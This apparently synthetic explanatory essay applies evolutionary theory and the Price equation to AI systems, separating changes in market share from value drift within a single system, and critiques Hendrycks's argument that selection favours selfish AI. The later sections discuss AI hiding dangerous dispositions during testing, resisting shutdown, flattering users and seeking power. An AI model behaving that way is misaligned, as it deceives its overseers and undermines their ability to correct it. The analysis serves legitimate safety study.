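# Selection among unchanging AI systems versus value change within individual systems

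## Two ways the values in a population of AI systems can change

The values found across the AI systems in use can shift because people move from some systems to others or because the systems themselves change. Suppose researchers test AI assistants every year and find that the average assistant has become less candid, admitting doubt less often and going along with users' mistakes more often. Suppose also that there are only two assistants. Last year, assistant A gave candid answers in 90% of test conversations and accounted for 80% of use, while assistant B gave candid answers in 50% and accounted for the other 20%. The average, weighted by use, fell from 82% last year to 66% this year.

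Two different histories could produce that 66% average. Users may have moved to B, which now handles 60% of use, while neither assistant changed. Or users may have kept using the same assistants while A's score fell from 90% to 70%. An engineer could find out which happened by retesting A, which would still score 90% if only the users had moved.

Users moving from A to B is an example of selection. The population's average values shift because people copy, adopt or keep some systems more than others, even though no individual system changes. A becoming less candid is an example of within-system change. One system's values shift over its life through updates to its weights, through memory or accumulated context, or through edits to its instructions. Real populations will usually show some of both.

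A system's values are the stable dispositions that guide what it pursues and refuses, which testers infer from its behaviour across many tests. Its population share is the fraction of all AI use, running copies or decisions that it accounts for. A variant is a system that differs from others in the population in a trait it can pass on. Heredity, or retention, is the tendency of later systems to resemble the earlier ones that developers copied or built them from. Fitness is the rate at which others copy, adopt or imitate a system or variant, relative to its rivals. It does not imply merit, since an assistant that flatters users is fitter than its rivals if flattery leads more people to adopt it.

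An AI system's behaviour can change while its values stay the same. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI agents trade off finishing a task against keeping to a rule of conduct, includes an agent that gives each objective a fixed importance and picks its action from the resulting scores. The agent itself never changes, but as long as it gives the task some importance, raising the value of completing the task pushes the probability that the agent chooses it towards one. Researchers who survey the candour of AI assistants therefore have to ask the same questions each year, because otherwise they would mistake the effect of more tempting questions for a decline in values.

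### What can change after release

A language model's abilities and dispositions lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer usually stops adjusting them when the model is released, and the weights are then called frozen. Conversations don't change frozen weights, so all copies of the model have the same dispositions, however many there are. Their answers can still differ because most products add some randomness and because the text each copy is given affects its answers. That text includes standing instructions from the company running the product.

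Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to give a model a specialty or a particular manner. It changes the model's weights, so it can also change its values. Fine-tuning normally produces a new set of weights and leaves the original intact, so anyone who still has the original can keep running it.

Memory can change how an assistant behaves while its weights stay frozen. A product with memory stores notes outside the weights, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task, and adds the relevant ones to the text that the model reads in later conversations. As a result, the assistant may treat a user differently in June than it did in January. The accumulated text, or context, of a single long conversation can have a similar effect until the conversation ends.

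In a version update, the developer puts a different model behind the same product name, and users may not notice. The old model's weights stay the same, but the model stops receiving traffic. A developer can also rewrite a model's standing instructions, which takes minutes and doesn't change the weights.

So a model's weights change after release only if someone trains them further, while its notes, context and instructions may change every day.

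### Stars, giraffes and a classroom

Levins and Lewontin (1983) drew this distinction in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* to explain what was new in Darwin's theory. Theories of history before Darwin were "transformational", meaning that a collection of things changed because each thing in it changed. Their modern example is the stars, which evolve as a group only because each star goes through a long stable phase, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out. Lamarck's account of the giraffe was also transformational, since each giraffe stretched for the treetops and passed a slightly longer neck to its young. Darwin's theory was "variational". Individuals differ from the start, and some types persist while others disappear, so the make-up of the group changes even if no individual does.

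People are strongly drawn to transformational thinking. The psychologist Shtulman (2006) lists theorists from Lamarck to Bergson who understood evolution as the transformation of a species' essence and proposed various mechanisms for it. A sentence such as "AI has become less candid" is easily read the same way, as though a single AI had changed its habits.

Lewontin's contrast matches the two routes closely but imperfectly. In the theories he called transformational, change unfolds from inside, through stages in a set order, and the outside world can only start or block it. Change within an AI system need not follow this pattern, because a developer can fine-tune a model in almost any direction and later train it back. The distinction between change in a population's members and change in their proportions still applies to AI.

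Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrates the contrast in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom where all the pupils read well. One explanation is that the school admitted only children who could already read well. Another is an account of how each pupil learned to read. The admission policy explains why the room contains only good readers, but not why any particular child reads well, since that child would have read just as well outside the room.

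Sober concluded that natural selection cannot, even in principle, explain why an individual organism has the traits it has, as *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) puts it. Philosophers still argue about this, and Helgeson's note replies to one critic, Bence Nanay, that his argument doesn't address Sober's position. The conclusion seems right for frozen assistants. B's growing share explains why the average user now meets less candour, but not why B lacks candour, which depends on how its developer trained it. The case is less clear once developers build new models from popular old ones, because B's success may then be part of the reason a successor with B's habits exists.

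### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ in their traits (variation), those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he held that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

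Because these conditions are so general, people can apply them to software. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems already meet them. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another; GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent; and some models survive in the market while others are dropped. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page of the AI Safety Book textbook, defines retention more broadly, counting learning from an earlier model's behaviour as well as direct copying. On that view, a trait can pass between systems that share no weights.

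None of the three conditions requires an individual to change. Variation means that systems differ from one another at a given moment, heredity means that descendants resemble the systems they came from, and differential fitness means that some variants reproduce faster than others. Lewontin's examples include molecules, which do not learn. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. When they added a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a tube that began with equal numbers would hold about 1,400 mutants for every ordinary strand after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither would have gained on the other. A variant's fitness depends on its setting, and the same must be true of an assistant that sells well to hurried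 office workers and badly to doctors.

Selection can occur without a struggle for resources. Lewontin points out that it occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. Likewise, an AI market in which every product is gaining users can shift towards the less candid products if those gain users faster.

Lewontin later called the three conditions sufficient as well as necessary. They are not quite sufficient, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith shows in *Evolution and Natural Selection* with a population of two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the next generation again has two of each. The population has variation, imperfect heredity and a difference in fitness, yet it doesn't change. The average candor of AI assistants could stay the same in a similar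 way if less candid assistants always sold better but their developers partly corrected this in each successor. The average would then hide two opposing effects, which is one reason to measure them separately with the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population average into a selection part and a within-system part.

### Why a lasting trend needs new variants

Selection by itself changes only the share of users each existing system has. If A stays at 90% and B at 50%, the average cannot fall below 50%, however many users B wins. Once B has them all, selection can't change the average any further because only one system is in use.

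Lo and Zhao (2026) formalise this point as a theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, the environment changes and a new behaviour becomes the one that yields the fastest growth. A fraction *q*₀ of the population already behaves in the new way, and the rest behave in the old way. If behaviours are fixed, the population adapts only as the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. As *q*₀ becomes very small, the expected time to adapt grows like log(1/*q*₀)/Δ, where Δ is that lineage's advantage in growth per generation. With Δ at 0.1, making the lineage initially a thousand times rarer adds roughly 69 generations. At *q*₀ = 0 the time is infinite, because selection cannot spread a behaviour that no member of the population has.

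If the old-fashioned lineage can also learn, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on, the expected wait stays bounded even if *q*₀ is zero. A lineage that closes a tenth of the remaining gap per generation covers nine tenths of the original distance in 22 generations. Lo and Zhao assume that learning always moves in the right direction, so their result concerns how fast and how far a lineage can move, but real training can also move in the wrong direction. They also leave out mutation, which could supply a missing behaviour without any learning.

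New variants of AI systems come from developers who train new models, from anyone who fine-tunes an existing one, and from systems that change in use. Selection also affects this supply. By making a useful precursor common, it multiplies the places where the next step can occur, which is how a trait as intricate as the eye becomes reachable. Godfrey-Smith makes this point in reply to the botanist Hugo de Vries, who called natural selection a mere sieve. If developers start their next models from this year's most popular ones, then users' choices have shaped the starting point for next year's variants, and candour could decline well past B's 50%. Frozen weights would not prevent this, because they limit what one model can become but not how later models in its line can differ from it.

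### What counts as one system

The distinction between selection and change within a system assumes that one can say where one system ends and another begins. This is usually easy in biology, but an AI system can reasonably be defined in at least three ways: as a set of weights, as a set of weights together with its memory, or as a product whose underlying model the developer replaces from time to time.

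OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem, in September 2026. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions them to illustrate how instances of one lineage may share weights and infrastructure, so that one failure can affect many of them together. If a system is defined by its weights, agents that run on the same weights are a single system with thousands of copies. If memory is also part of the system, each agent that keeps its own notes is a separate system, and these systems can diverge.

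The same choice decides how to classify an assistant that becomes more deferential as notes about its user accumulate. If the notes count as part of the system, this is within-system change; if they don't, the same frozen system is responding to new surroundings, much as an organism does. For example, the temperature at which a fruit fly develops affects its eyes without changing its genes. Levins and Lewontin report that flies with normal genes grow about 1,100 light-receptor cells in each eye at 15°C and only 750 at 30°C.

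Version updates are the most troublesome case because they are so common. Suppose a company replaces a candid model with a less candid one under the same name. If each product counts as a system, the product's values have changed. But if each set of weights counts as a system, no system has changed. The company has replaced one system with another, which is selection, made quickly by a single company with a very large share of the population. A user deciding whether to trust the product tomorrow has reason to count products, while an auditor certifying a particular file of weights has reason to count weights. Either choice is defensible if the analyst makes it before measuring and keeps to it.

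Whether a change counts as selection can depend on the scale at which it is described. An animal that learns by trial and error produces many behaviours and keeps those that turn out well, which is a kind of selection. Godfrey-Smith points out a difference from reproduction, since a successful behaviour does not itself make more behaviours. Something in the brain registers the good result and produces similar behaviour later. Similarly, there may be selection among behaviours inside an AI system that learns from feedback, but at the level of a population of whole systems, that learning is within-system change.

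Boudry was responding to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems over those that serve people. An argument of this kind might require systems that change as they run, or a population of frozen systems might be enough. Which safeguards would help depends on the answer, because a test before release reveals little about how a system will behave after months of learning, and a rule that keeps weights frozen doesn't stop users from moving to a less candid competing system.

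## Separating the two routes with the Price equation

George Price found an equation that measures the effect of each route. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) uses it to follow the frequency of a gene from parents to offspring, but Price thought it would work outside genetics too. He gave the example of a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, those who pass have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, and a version of the equation with only a selection term gives the difference. If the course also changes the students' IQs, the full equation adds a second term for that change.

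Price extended the mathematics in 1972. The general form applies to any two collections of things that can be matched up, biological or not, as Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains. For AI systems, let *z* be a system's score for some value, such as the fraction of test questions it answers honestly. Let *w* be the factor by which its use, or its number of running copies, grows between two dates. So *w* is 1 if use is flat, 4 if it quadruples and 0 if the developer retires the system. Then:

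mean(*w*) × change in mean(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × change in *z*)

Every average weights each system by its population share at the first date. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and score, which is positive if higher-scoring systems tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. E(*w* × change in *z*) is the average of each system's own change in score, multiplied by its growth. Dividing each term by mean(*w*) gives the contributions of selection and within-system change, respectively, to the change in the average score. If every system is frozen, with no memory and fixed instructions, the within-system term is zero.

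### Deriving it

The derivation needs only the definition of an average. Let *q* be a system's share of use at the first date.

1. The average score at the first date, mean(*z*), is the sum of *q* × *z* over all the systems.
2. Total use grows by mean(*w*), which is the sum of *q* × *w*. A system whose own use grows by *w* therefore ends with a share of *q* × *w* / mean(*w*).
3. Its score at the second date is *z* + (change in *z*). Multiplying each new share by each new score and adding up gives the new average.
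4. Subtract the old average from the new one and multiply the result by mean(*w*). This leaves the sum of *q* × *w* × *z*, minus mean(*w*) × mean(*z*), plus the sum of *q* × *w* × (change in *z*).
5. The mean of a product minus the product of the means is the definition of covariance, so the first two pieces are Cov(*w*, *z*). The last piece is E(*w* × change in *z*).

These steps don't depend on why systems grow or change. Many authors define *w* relative to the population average, so mean(*w*) equals 1 and drops out of the left-hand side.

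### A worked example

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for honesty and accounts for 80% of use, while model B scores 0.5 and accounts for 20%. Over a year, B's use quadruples and A's stays the same. In one scenario, neither model changes. In the other, A's score also falls by 0.1 because of what accumulates in its memory.

| | Share before | Growth (*w*) | Share after | Score before | Score after, neither changes | Score after, A declines |
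|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 20% | 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 1.6 | | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Mean growth is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.12, and mean(*w*) × mean(*z*) is 1.6 × 0.82 = 1.312. The covariance is therefore 1.12 − 1.312 = −0.192, and dividing it by mean growth gives −0.12. Selection alone lowers the average of *z* from 0.82 to 0.70.

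If A also declines, the within-system term is 0.8 × 1 × (−0.1) = −0.08, which becomes −0.05 after division by 1.6. The average ends at 0.65.

A's decline contributes −0.05 rather than −0.08 because A handles only half of all use by the end of the year. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the convention used here, in which the selection term holds scores at their old values and the other term holds shares at their new ones. The opposite convention is equally consistent. It weights A's decline by its old share, giving −0.08, and the movement of users by the new scores, giving −0.09. The total is −0.17 either way, but two analysts with the same data could correctly report different splits.

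The two terms can also cancel. Suppose A stays as it was and B's developer retrains B, raising its score from 0.5 to 0.74 while its use quadruples. The within-system term is then +0.12 and the selection term is −0.12, so the average stays at 0.82.

### What a covariance leaves open

B may have grown because it was cheaper, so the negative covariance in the example doesn't mean that users dislike honesty. Price's *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published posthumously in 1995, illustrates this point with a prospector who picks out mineral samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur alongside the gold, the prospector collects silver too, without being able to recognise it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts a similar case from animal breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness,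 and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

The covariance is −0.192 regardless of why B grew, but the reason affects what happens next. An equally cheap and more honest rival could reverse the trend if B won users on price, but probably not if B won them by telling people what they wanted to hear.

Chance is another possible reason. The equation as used above takes actual growth, so a lucky year for B counts toward the selection term. Gardner shows how to remove luck by replacing each system's actual growth with its expected growth, averaged over possible outcomes.

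### Accounting without a forecast

The equation follows from definitions alone, so it is true of any data and predicts nothing. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues criticised it for this, comparing it to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. *The Mathematics of Evolution*, a 2022 paper, cites Nowak and Highfield's similar complaint that the equation is a mere tautology, and Frank's reply that this is a strength. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that the aim is to score more goals. Similarly, the equation defines selection in general, which a model of one population can't do.

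That defence seems right, but it means that a forecast needs more than the equation. Suppose we want to predict the average honesty score a year after it reached 0.70. If B's growth came from a one-off discount and both models now grow at the same rate, the average stays at 0.70. If B quadruples again while A stays flat, B's share rises to 80% and the average falls to 0.58. The equation fits both futures equally well, so choosing between them requires a theory of *w*, an account of why some systems spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers one, in which competition favours selfish systems.

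*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), which sets out a general formalism for what persists in a population, likewise treats the Price equation as accounting that does not specify what determines growth rates. Forecasting the within-system term also requires a theory of how memory or training will change each system.

### New models with no parent

The derivation matches every system at the second date with exactly one system at the first. A model trained from scratch during the year has no match. Its use at the first date was zero, so calculating its growth factor would require dividing by zero.

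Suppose a new model C, with a score of 0.3, has taken 20% of use by the end of the year, and unchanged A and B split the rest equally. The average is then 0.62 instead of 0.70. The simplest fix is to add a term for newcomers, equal to C's share multiplied by the gap between its score and the average of the others, or 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.08. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives a more general solution. Its equation allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including arrivals from outside such as migrants, and Price's equation is a special case of it. It would also suit a model that has several parents because it learned from the outputs of several earlier models.

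If C's developer made it by fine-tuning B, an analyst could instead count C as B's offspring. B's line then grows from 20% of use to 60%, and its average score falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. The total change is still −0.20, but it now splits into −0.16 from selection and −0.04 from the difference between parent and offspring, which biologists call transmission. Transmission equals within-system change only if each entry follows the same system from one date to the next. Here it is −0.04 even though B never changed, so a transmission figure from a population that includes successors is not evidence that any system drifted in use.

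### The choice of unit

Whether we count products or model versions determines which term of the equation records a version update. For example, a product's old model might score 0.9 and handle 99% of conversations, while a preview of its replacement scores 0.6 and handles 1%. If the company then moves everyone to the new model, the product's average score falls from 0.897 to 0.6. The whole drop of 0.297 counts as within-system change if the unit is the product, but as selection if the unit is the model version.

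A figure for selection is therefore close to meaningless unless the report names the unit of selection. According to Gardner, any claim about selection involves a unit, the population to which the units belong, a trait and a measure of success.

An analyst can also apply the equation at two levels. In the worked example, A's decline from 0.9 to 0.8 came from memory, but a company could have produced the same decline by keeping A's name and sending half of its traffic to a second version scoring 0.7. An analyst comparing products would then classify the resulting −0.05 as within-system change, while one comparing versions inside product A would classify it as selection.

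Soubki and colleagues study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its rewarded answers more probable. They use a far smaller unit, treating each pairing of a prompt with a possible answer as a member of the population. An answer's share is the probability that the model gives it, and its growth is that probability after a training step divided by the probability before. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero and all the change in the model's behaviour is selection among answers.

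One test of this accounting used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In the runs where the hint was right at least half the time, five out of nine models followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Where hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect by the end of training. Averaged over runs, the sum of the selection terms came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. If the unit is the whole model, however, the five that learned to follow wrong hints are cases of within-system change, because training altered their weights.

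Frank goes further and shows that natural selection and the standard methods for training neural networks share one mathematical form. The variation among a population's members determines how far selection can move the average, and the local geometry of the problem has the same role in a single learning system. Because the form is the same, only the choice of unit can determine whether a given case is selection or learning.

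### How selection runs out

When types are fixed, step 2 of the derivation applies every year. A system's new share is its old share times its growth, divided by mean growth, a rule biologists call replicator dynamics. If B quadruples each year while A stays flat, B's share goes from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. The average honesty score falls from 0.82 to 0.70, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.51, approaching B's score of 0.5.

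The slowdown comes from the covariance, which equals the variance in scores multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of growth against score. As B takes over, nearly all use goes to systems with the same score, so the variance and the covariance both shrink towards zero.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives a related result, first proved by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, by substituting fitness for *z*. Without mutation, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the example, it rises from 1.6 to 2.5 and then 3.4, approaching a limit of 4, which is B's growth rate and the highest fitness in the original population. Honesty falls throughout because the fitter model happens to be less honest.

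With constant growth rates, the average ends at the score of the fittest type, though it may not move there directly. If B started rare enough, a third model that scored 0.2 and tripled its use each year could pull the average well below 0.5 before B overtook it. Growth rates may also depend on shares. If B's advantage disappears once the users who care most about price have switched to it, the population may settle at a mixture. In all these cases, the average stays between the lowest and highest scores present at the start.

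Repeated variation removes that limit. Suppose the developer of a model scoring 0.5 releases two successors, scoring 0.55 and 0.45, and all users move to the less honest one. The developer then builds the next pair from that model, again 0.05 above and below it. After six rounds the score is 0.2, lower than any system in the original population scored, and no model has changed after release. In each round the successors' average score equals their parent's, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the entire fall.

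Harris studies what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore models the possible designs as an infinite tree in which a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness may not rise in this model, because a line of programs could keep producing worse designs. It converges to a maximum if fitness has an upper bound and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. That maximum is the highest fitness that any chain of redesigns can reach, which may be far above anything in the starting population.

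Learning can take a model past the old limit even if it has no rivals. If A were the only model in use, the covariance would be zero, yet further training could lower its score from 0.9 to 0.3. But some learning has its own limit at the level of single answers. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple policy with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts and found that a trait correlated with reward can't spread if none of the actions shows it. This limit is weak for a language model, which gives almost any text some small probability. Training on examples written by someone else can weaken it further, since the model doesn't have to produce the behaviour first.

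### Whether selection explains one system's values

Sober concluded that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it has. Philosophers call this the Negative View. Karen Neander defended the opposite, the Positive View. She argued that selection is cumulative because it makes useful precursors common, and this affects the traits later individuals are born with.

Sober's reply depends on the exact question, which *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* (Helgeson, 2015) states as whether selection explains why an organism has a trait rather than that same organism lacking it. If selection favours the first of two asexual organisms, that organism survives and leaves an offspring with its trait. If selection had favoured the second, that organism would have left a different offspring with a different trait. According to Sober, selection explains why the first offspring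 exists instead of the second, but not why the first offspring has its trait.

In the AI version, a company has a flattering model and a candid one, and builds its next model, D, by fine-tuning whichever is more popular. Users prefer the flattering one, and D flatters too. Sober would conclude that users' choices explain why the company made D rather than a candid model, while D's starting weights and training explain why D flatters. Neander would conclude that users' choices also help explain why D flatters, because they determined which model the company fine-tuned.

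Helgeson argues that both sides need a rule for what counts as the same individual, although critics of Sober have usually written as if only he did. In everyday comparisons, continuity over time is enough. A runner who says "if only I had trained harder" is talking about one person, because that person existed before the training began. But an organism born generations after the imagined change did not exist before it, so continuity can't settle whether it is the same individual. Helgeson thinks the Positive View may have a more charitable reading, but that on this reading it no longer contradicts Sober.

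How the rule applies to AI depends on what counts as the individual. If the individual is a set of weights, a candid model built from the other parent would have been a different model, and Sober's conclusion follows. If the individual is a product, the case is more like the runner's. The product existed before users chose, and it makes sense to say that the same product would have been more candid had they chosen differently. Neander's conclusion then looks natural, but the selection was among model versions, and the product itself underwent within-system change.

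## What the argument that natural selection favors selfish AI relies on

Hendrycks bases his forecast of selfish AI on competition between agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies and states will compete by adopting the most effective agents, he argues, and those agents will tend to be selfish. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Agents will differ, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others. Competition will also weaken the safety measures that people might use to decide which ones spread.
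2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. It can produce altruism, as it has in ants, but the conditions for that won't hold between AI systems and humans.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If natural selection *may* dominate, it follows only that the most influential agents may be selfish. Hendrycks narrows the gap by arguing that evolution is certain once Lewontin's three conditions hold, so that only its intensity is in doubt. He expects intense selection if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce. He doesn't measure any of these, and only the speed of adaptation has much to do with whether individual systems change.

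An AI is "selfish" here if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks compares it to a male lion, which often kills cubs fathered by another male so that their mother will mate again sooner. The lion doesn't intend to spread its genes, but other genes would soon outcompete a gene for kindness to all cubs. By the same standard, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. An AI that helps other AIs but not humans usually counts as selfish too. A model with frozen weights can fit this definition as easily as one that learns, because the definition concerns the effects of behaviour, regardless of its origin.

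### Where the variation comes from

Hendrycks doesn't separate selection from within-system change, and his examples of how agents come to differ and pass on their traits include both. The table sorts these examples by route. Its last two columns show whether each would still operate if every deployed system were frozen, and whether it would if a single system handled all use and had no rivals.

| What Hendrycks describes | Route | Every system frozen | One system, no rivals |
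|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers build different agents | Selection | Yes | No |
| Customers set up agents with their own goals and weaker rules | Selection | Yes | No |
| Companies imitate their rivals' successful products | Selection | Yes | No |
| AI systems design their successors | Depends on what counts as one system | Yes | Only as a single line of descent |
| Agents alter their own strategies and keep the best | Within-system change | No | Yes |
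| A slightly selfish agent becomes more selfish after testing | Within-system change | No | Yes |
| Agents edit themselves to value their own spread | Within-system change, followed by selection | No | The editing may happen, but it brings no advantage |

Much of the argument depends on the rules customers give their agents. Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law". A less responsible company might only tell its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The company creates a new variant if it sets up a new agent with this weaker rule, but changes an existing agent if it rewrites the rule for one already at work. The underlying frozen model may be the same in both cases.

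AI systems that build other AI systems are harder to classify. Hendrycks expects them eventually to run the projects that develop new AIs, copying their own code and editing it as easily as any other program. Each successor could be a new system that never changes once it is running, in which case the process would be selection among fixed variants. But someone who sees the whole series as one AI improving itself would call it change within a system.

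### If every deployed system is frozen

Both of Hendrycks's premises could be true even if every agent ran on fixed weights, kept no memory and followed the same instructions until its owner retired it, while developers continued to release new agents. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught" would still have options that a strictly law-abiding agent lacks, and Hendrycks infers that it will generally do better.

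The inference gives the direction of the advantage but not its size. If agents with the weaker rule start with 1% of use and grow 1% faster per month than the others, they would need about 38 years to reach half of all use. With a 10% advantage, they would need four years. The advantage could also be negative. If an agent that breaks the law misjudges its chances one time in twenty, and getting caught costs twenty times as much as each success brings in, it loses money overall. So both the speed and the direction of the trend depend on how well people detect and punish misconduct.

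Resistance to shutdown could also spread among unchanging systems. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Operators will retire the first kind more often, so the second will make up more of the population over time, even though neither AI has learned anything or tried to survive.

Deception can spread in much the same way, because people are less likely to turn off agents that hide their dangerous tendencies. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road. That software didn't need to learn anything after the cars left the factory. Freezing an AI therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way in use as in tests, but it does mean that any hidden disposition is already present during testing,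 when a good enough inspection could find it.

Hendrycks's main historical evidence also concerns selection between designs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models later picked up abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated. With each step, AI became more capable and harder to understand. This trend didn't require any program to change after release, because developers built their next systems in the style that performed best.

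This history is weaker evidence that selection favours selfishness itself. In a technical appendix, Hendrycks gives more exact conditions for a trait to evolve by natural selection. One is that the trait must covary with how much information individuals leave behind, partly because it helps them leave more. Opacity doesn't obviously meet that condition. Developers adopted deep learning because it worked better, and opacity came with it, much as silver came with the gold in Price's example of the prospector. If someone built an equally capable system that people could inspect, competition might well favour it.

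Among AI systems that don't change, a trend toward selfishness would stop at the most selfish agent already in use unless developers kept building on their most successful agents. The same limit applied to honesty in the earlier examples.

Self-modification matters most to the argument's claim about speed. Hendrycks says that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. If developers release a new model every six months, only 140 generations fit into 70 years. An AI that redesigned itself a hundred times an hour would go through about 61 million in that time. But preventing individual systems from changing wouldn't necessarily slow evolution, because AI systems could produce new, unchanging successors just as quickly.

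The core of the argument relies on only two premises, that some systems spread faster than others because of their selfish traits and that developers keep supplying new variants. It doesn't require any system to change while in use. Boudry raises a separate objection about whether it matters that humans do the selecting.

### If systems learn but don't compete

If one AI handles all use and continues to learn, selection between systems cannot occur. The part of Hendrycks's argument that still applies is his description of an adaptive agent that starts out only slightly selfish. As the agent gains power or intelligence, it finds that selfish behaviour helps it achieve its other goals, and this success reinforces the behaviour. The agent could become more selfish long after testing has ended.

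An agent could well become more selfish as it learns, but natural selection isn't what makes this likely. The direction of change depends on what the agent's learning process rewards. If users reward honesty and can recognise it, the same process could make the agent more honest. Expecting selfishness in particular requires a reason to think it helps with most goals. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent grounds to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Hendrycks contrasts his view with such accounts, saying that they often depend on flaws in training or random failures, while evolution is a more robust process.

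One of Hendrycks's stories supports this reading. In it, a fictional company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task as well as a human can. OpenMind sells it so cheaply that nobody else develops a rival. Its trustworthy researchers shape nearly all advanced AI, and everything goes well. Hendrycks considers the story far too optimistic, but the danger is absent from it because there is no competition, even though the AI can learn.

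Fitness convergence depends on competition too. Hendrycks uses the term for a process in which AIs that can edit their own code come to value fitness directly. AIs that keep other values, such as beauty or human wellbeing, put effort into things that don't help them spread, so they lose out to AIs that don't. Eventually, the surviving AIs have fitness as their main goal. Competition removes the less fit variants that self-editing produces, so an AI without rivals could keep valuing beauty and still survive.

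The argument doesn't require self-editing. A developer could accidentally train an agent that values its own spread. If that agent did better than others in the market, frozen copies of it could take over. Freezing deployed systems would therefore slow fitness convergence and make it depend on what developers happen to build, but wouldn't rule it out.

### From "fit" to "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that part of the argument is nearly circular. He calls an agent fit if it spreads and selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its information. If that were the whole definition, the conclusion that the fittest agents are selfish would be unsurprising. It would also be less alarming, since a translation program that spreads because it translates well would count as selfish.

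Harm to others is the substantive part of selfishness, and Hendrycks sets a low bar for that too. His examples of selfish behaviour include automating jobs, charming users so that they object to switching an AI off, and helping people build AIs that perform better but are harder to interpret. Competition plausibly favours AIs that do some of these things. More evidence is needed to show that it favours agents that deceive their owners or seize power, which is what would make the conclusion catastrophic.

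Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread is mixed, starting with being useful to the user and then adding merely appearing useful, self-preservation and power-seeking. Which of these traits spreads most depends on what buyers can observe. An agent that only appears useful gains little if buyers can easily check its work. But Hendrycks points out that when an agent knows more than its users do, people may end up rewarding it for saying what they already believe, so his argument is strongest for work that buyers can't judge.

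Selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve self-preservation either. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives that share many of its genes. Similarly, a model that helps its developer build a replacement may spread its own traits if the replacement resembles it. Hendrycks adds that hoarding power can reduce fitness, and that an AI obsessed with making paperclips wouldn't do well among rivals without that obsession.

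### Whether cooperation could protect humans

Natural selection has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers several ways it might do so between AIs and humans. He thinks most of them will fail or backfire, and some of his reasons depend on whether AI systems can change.

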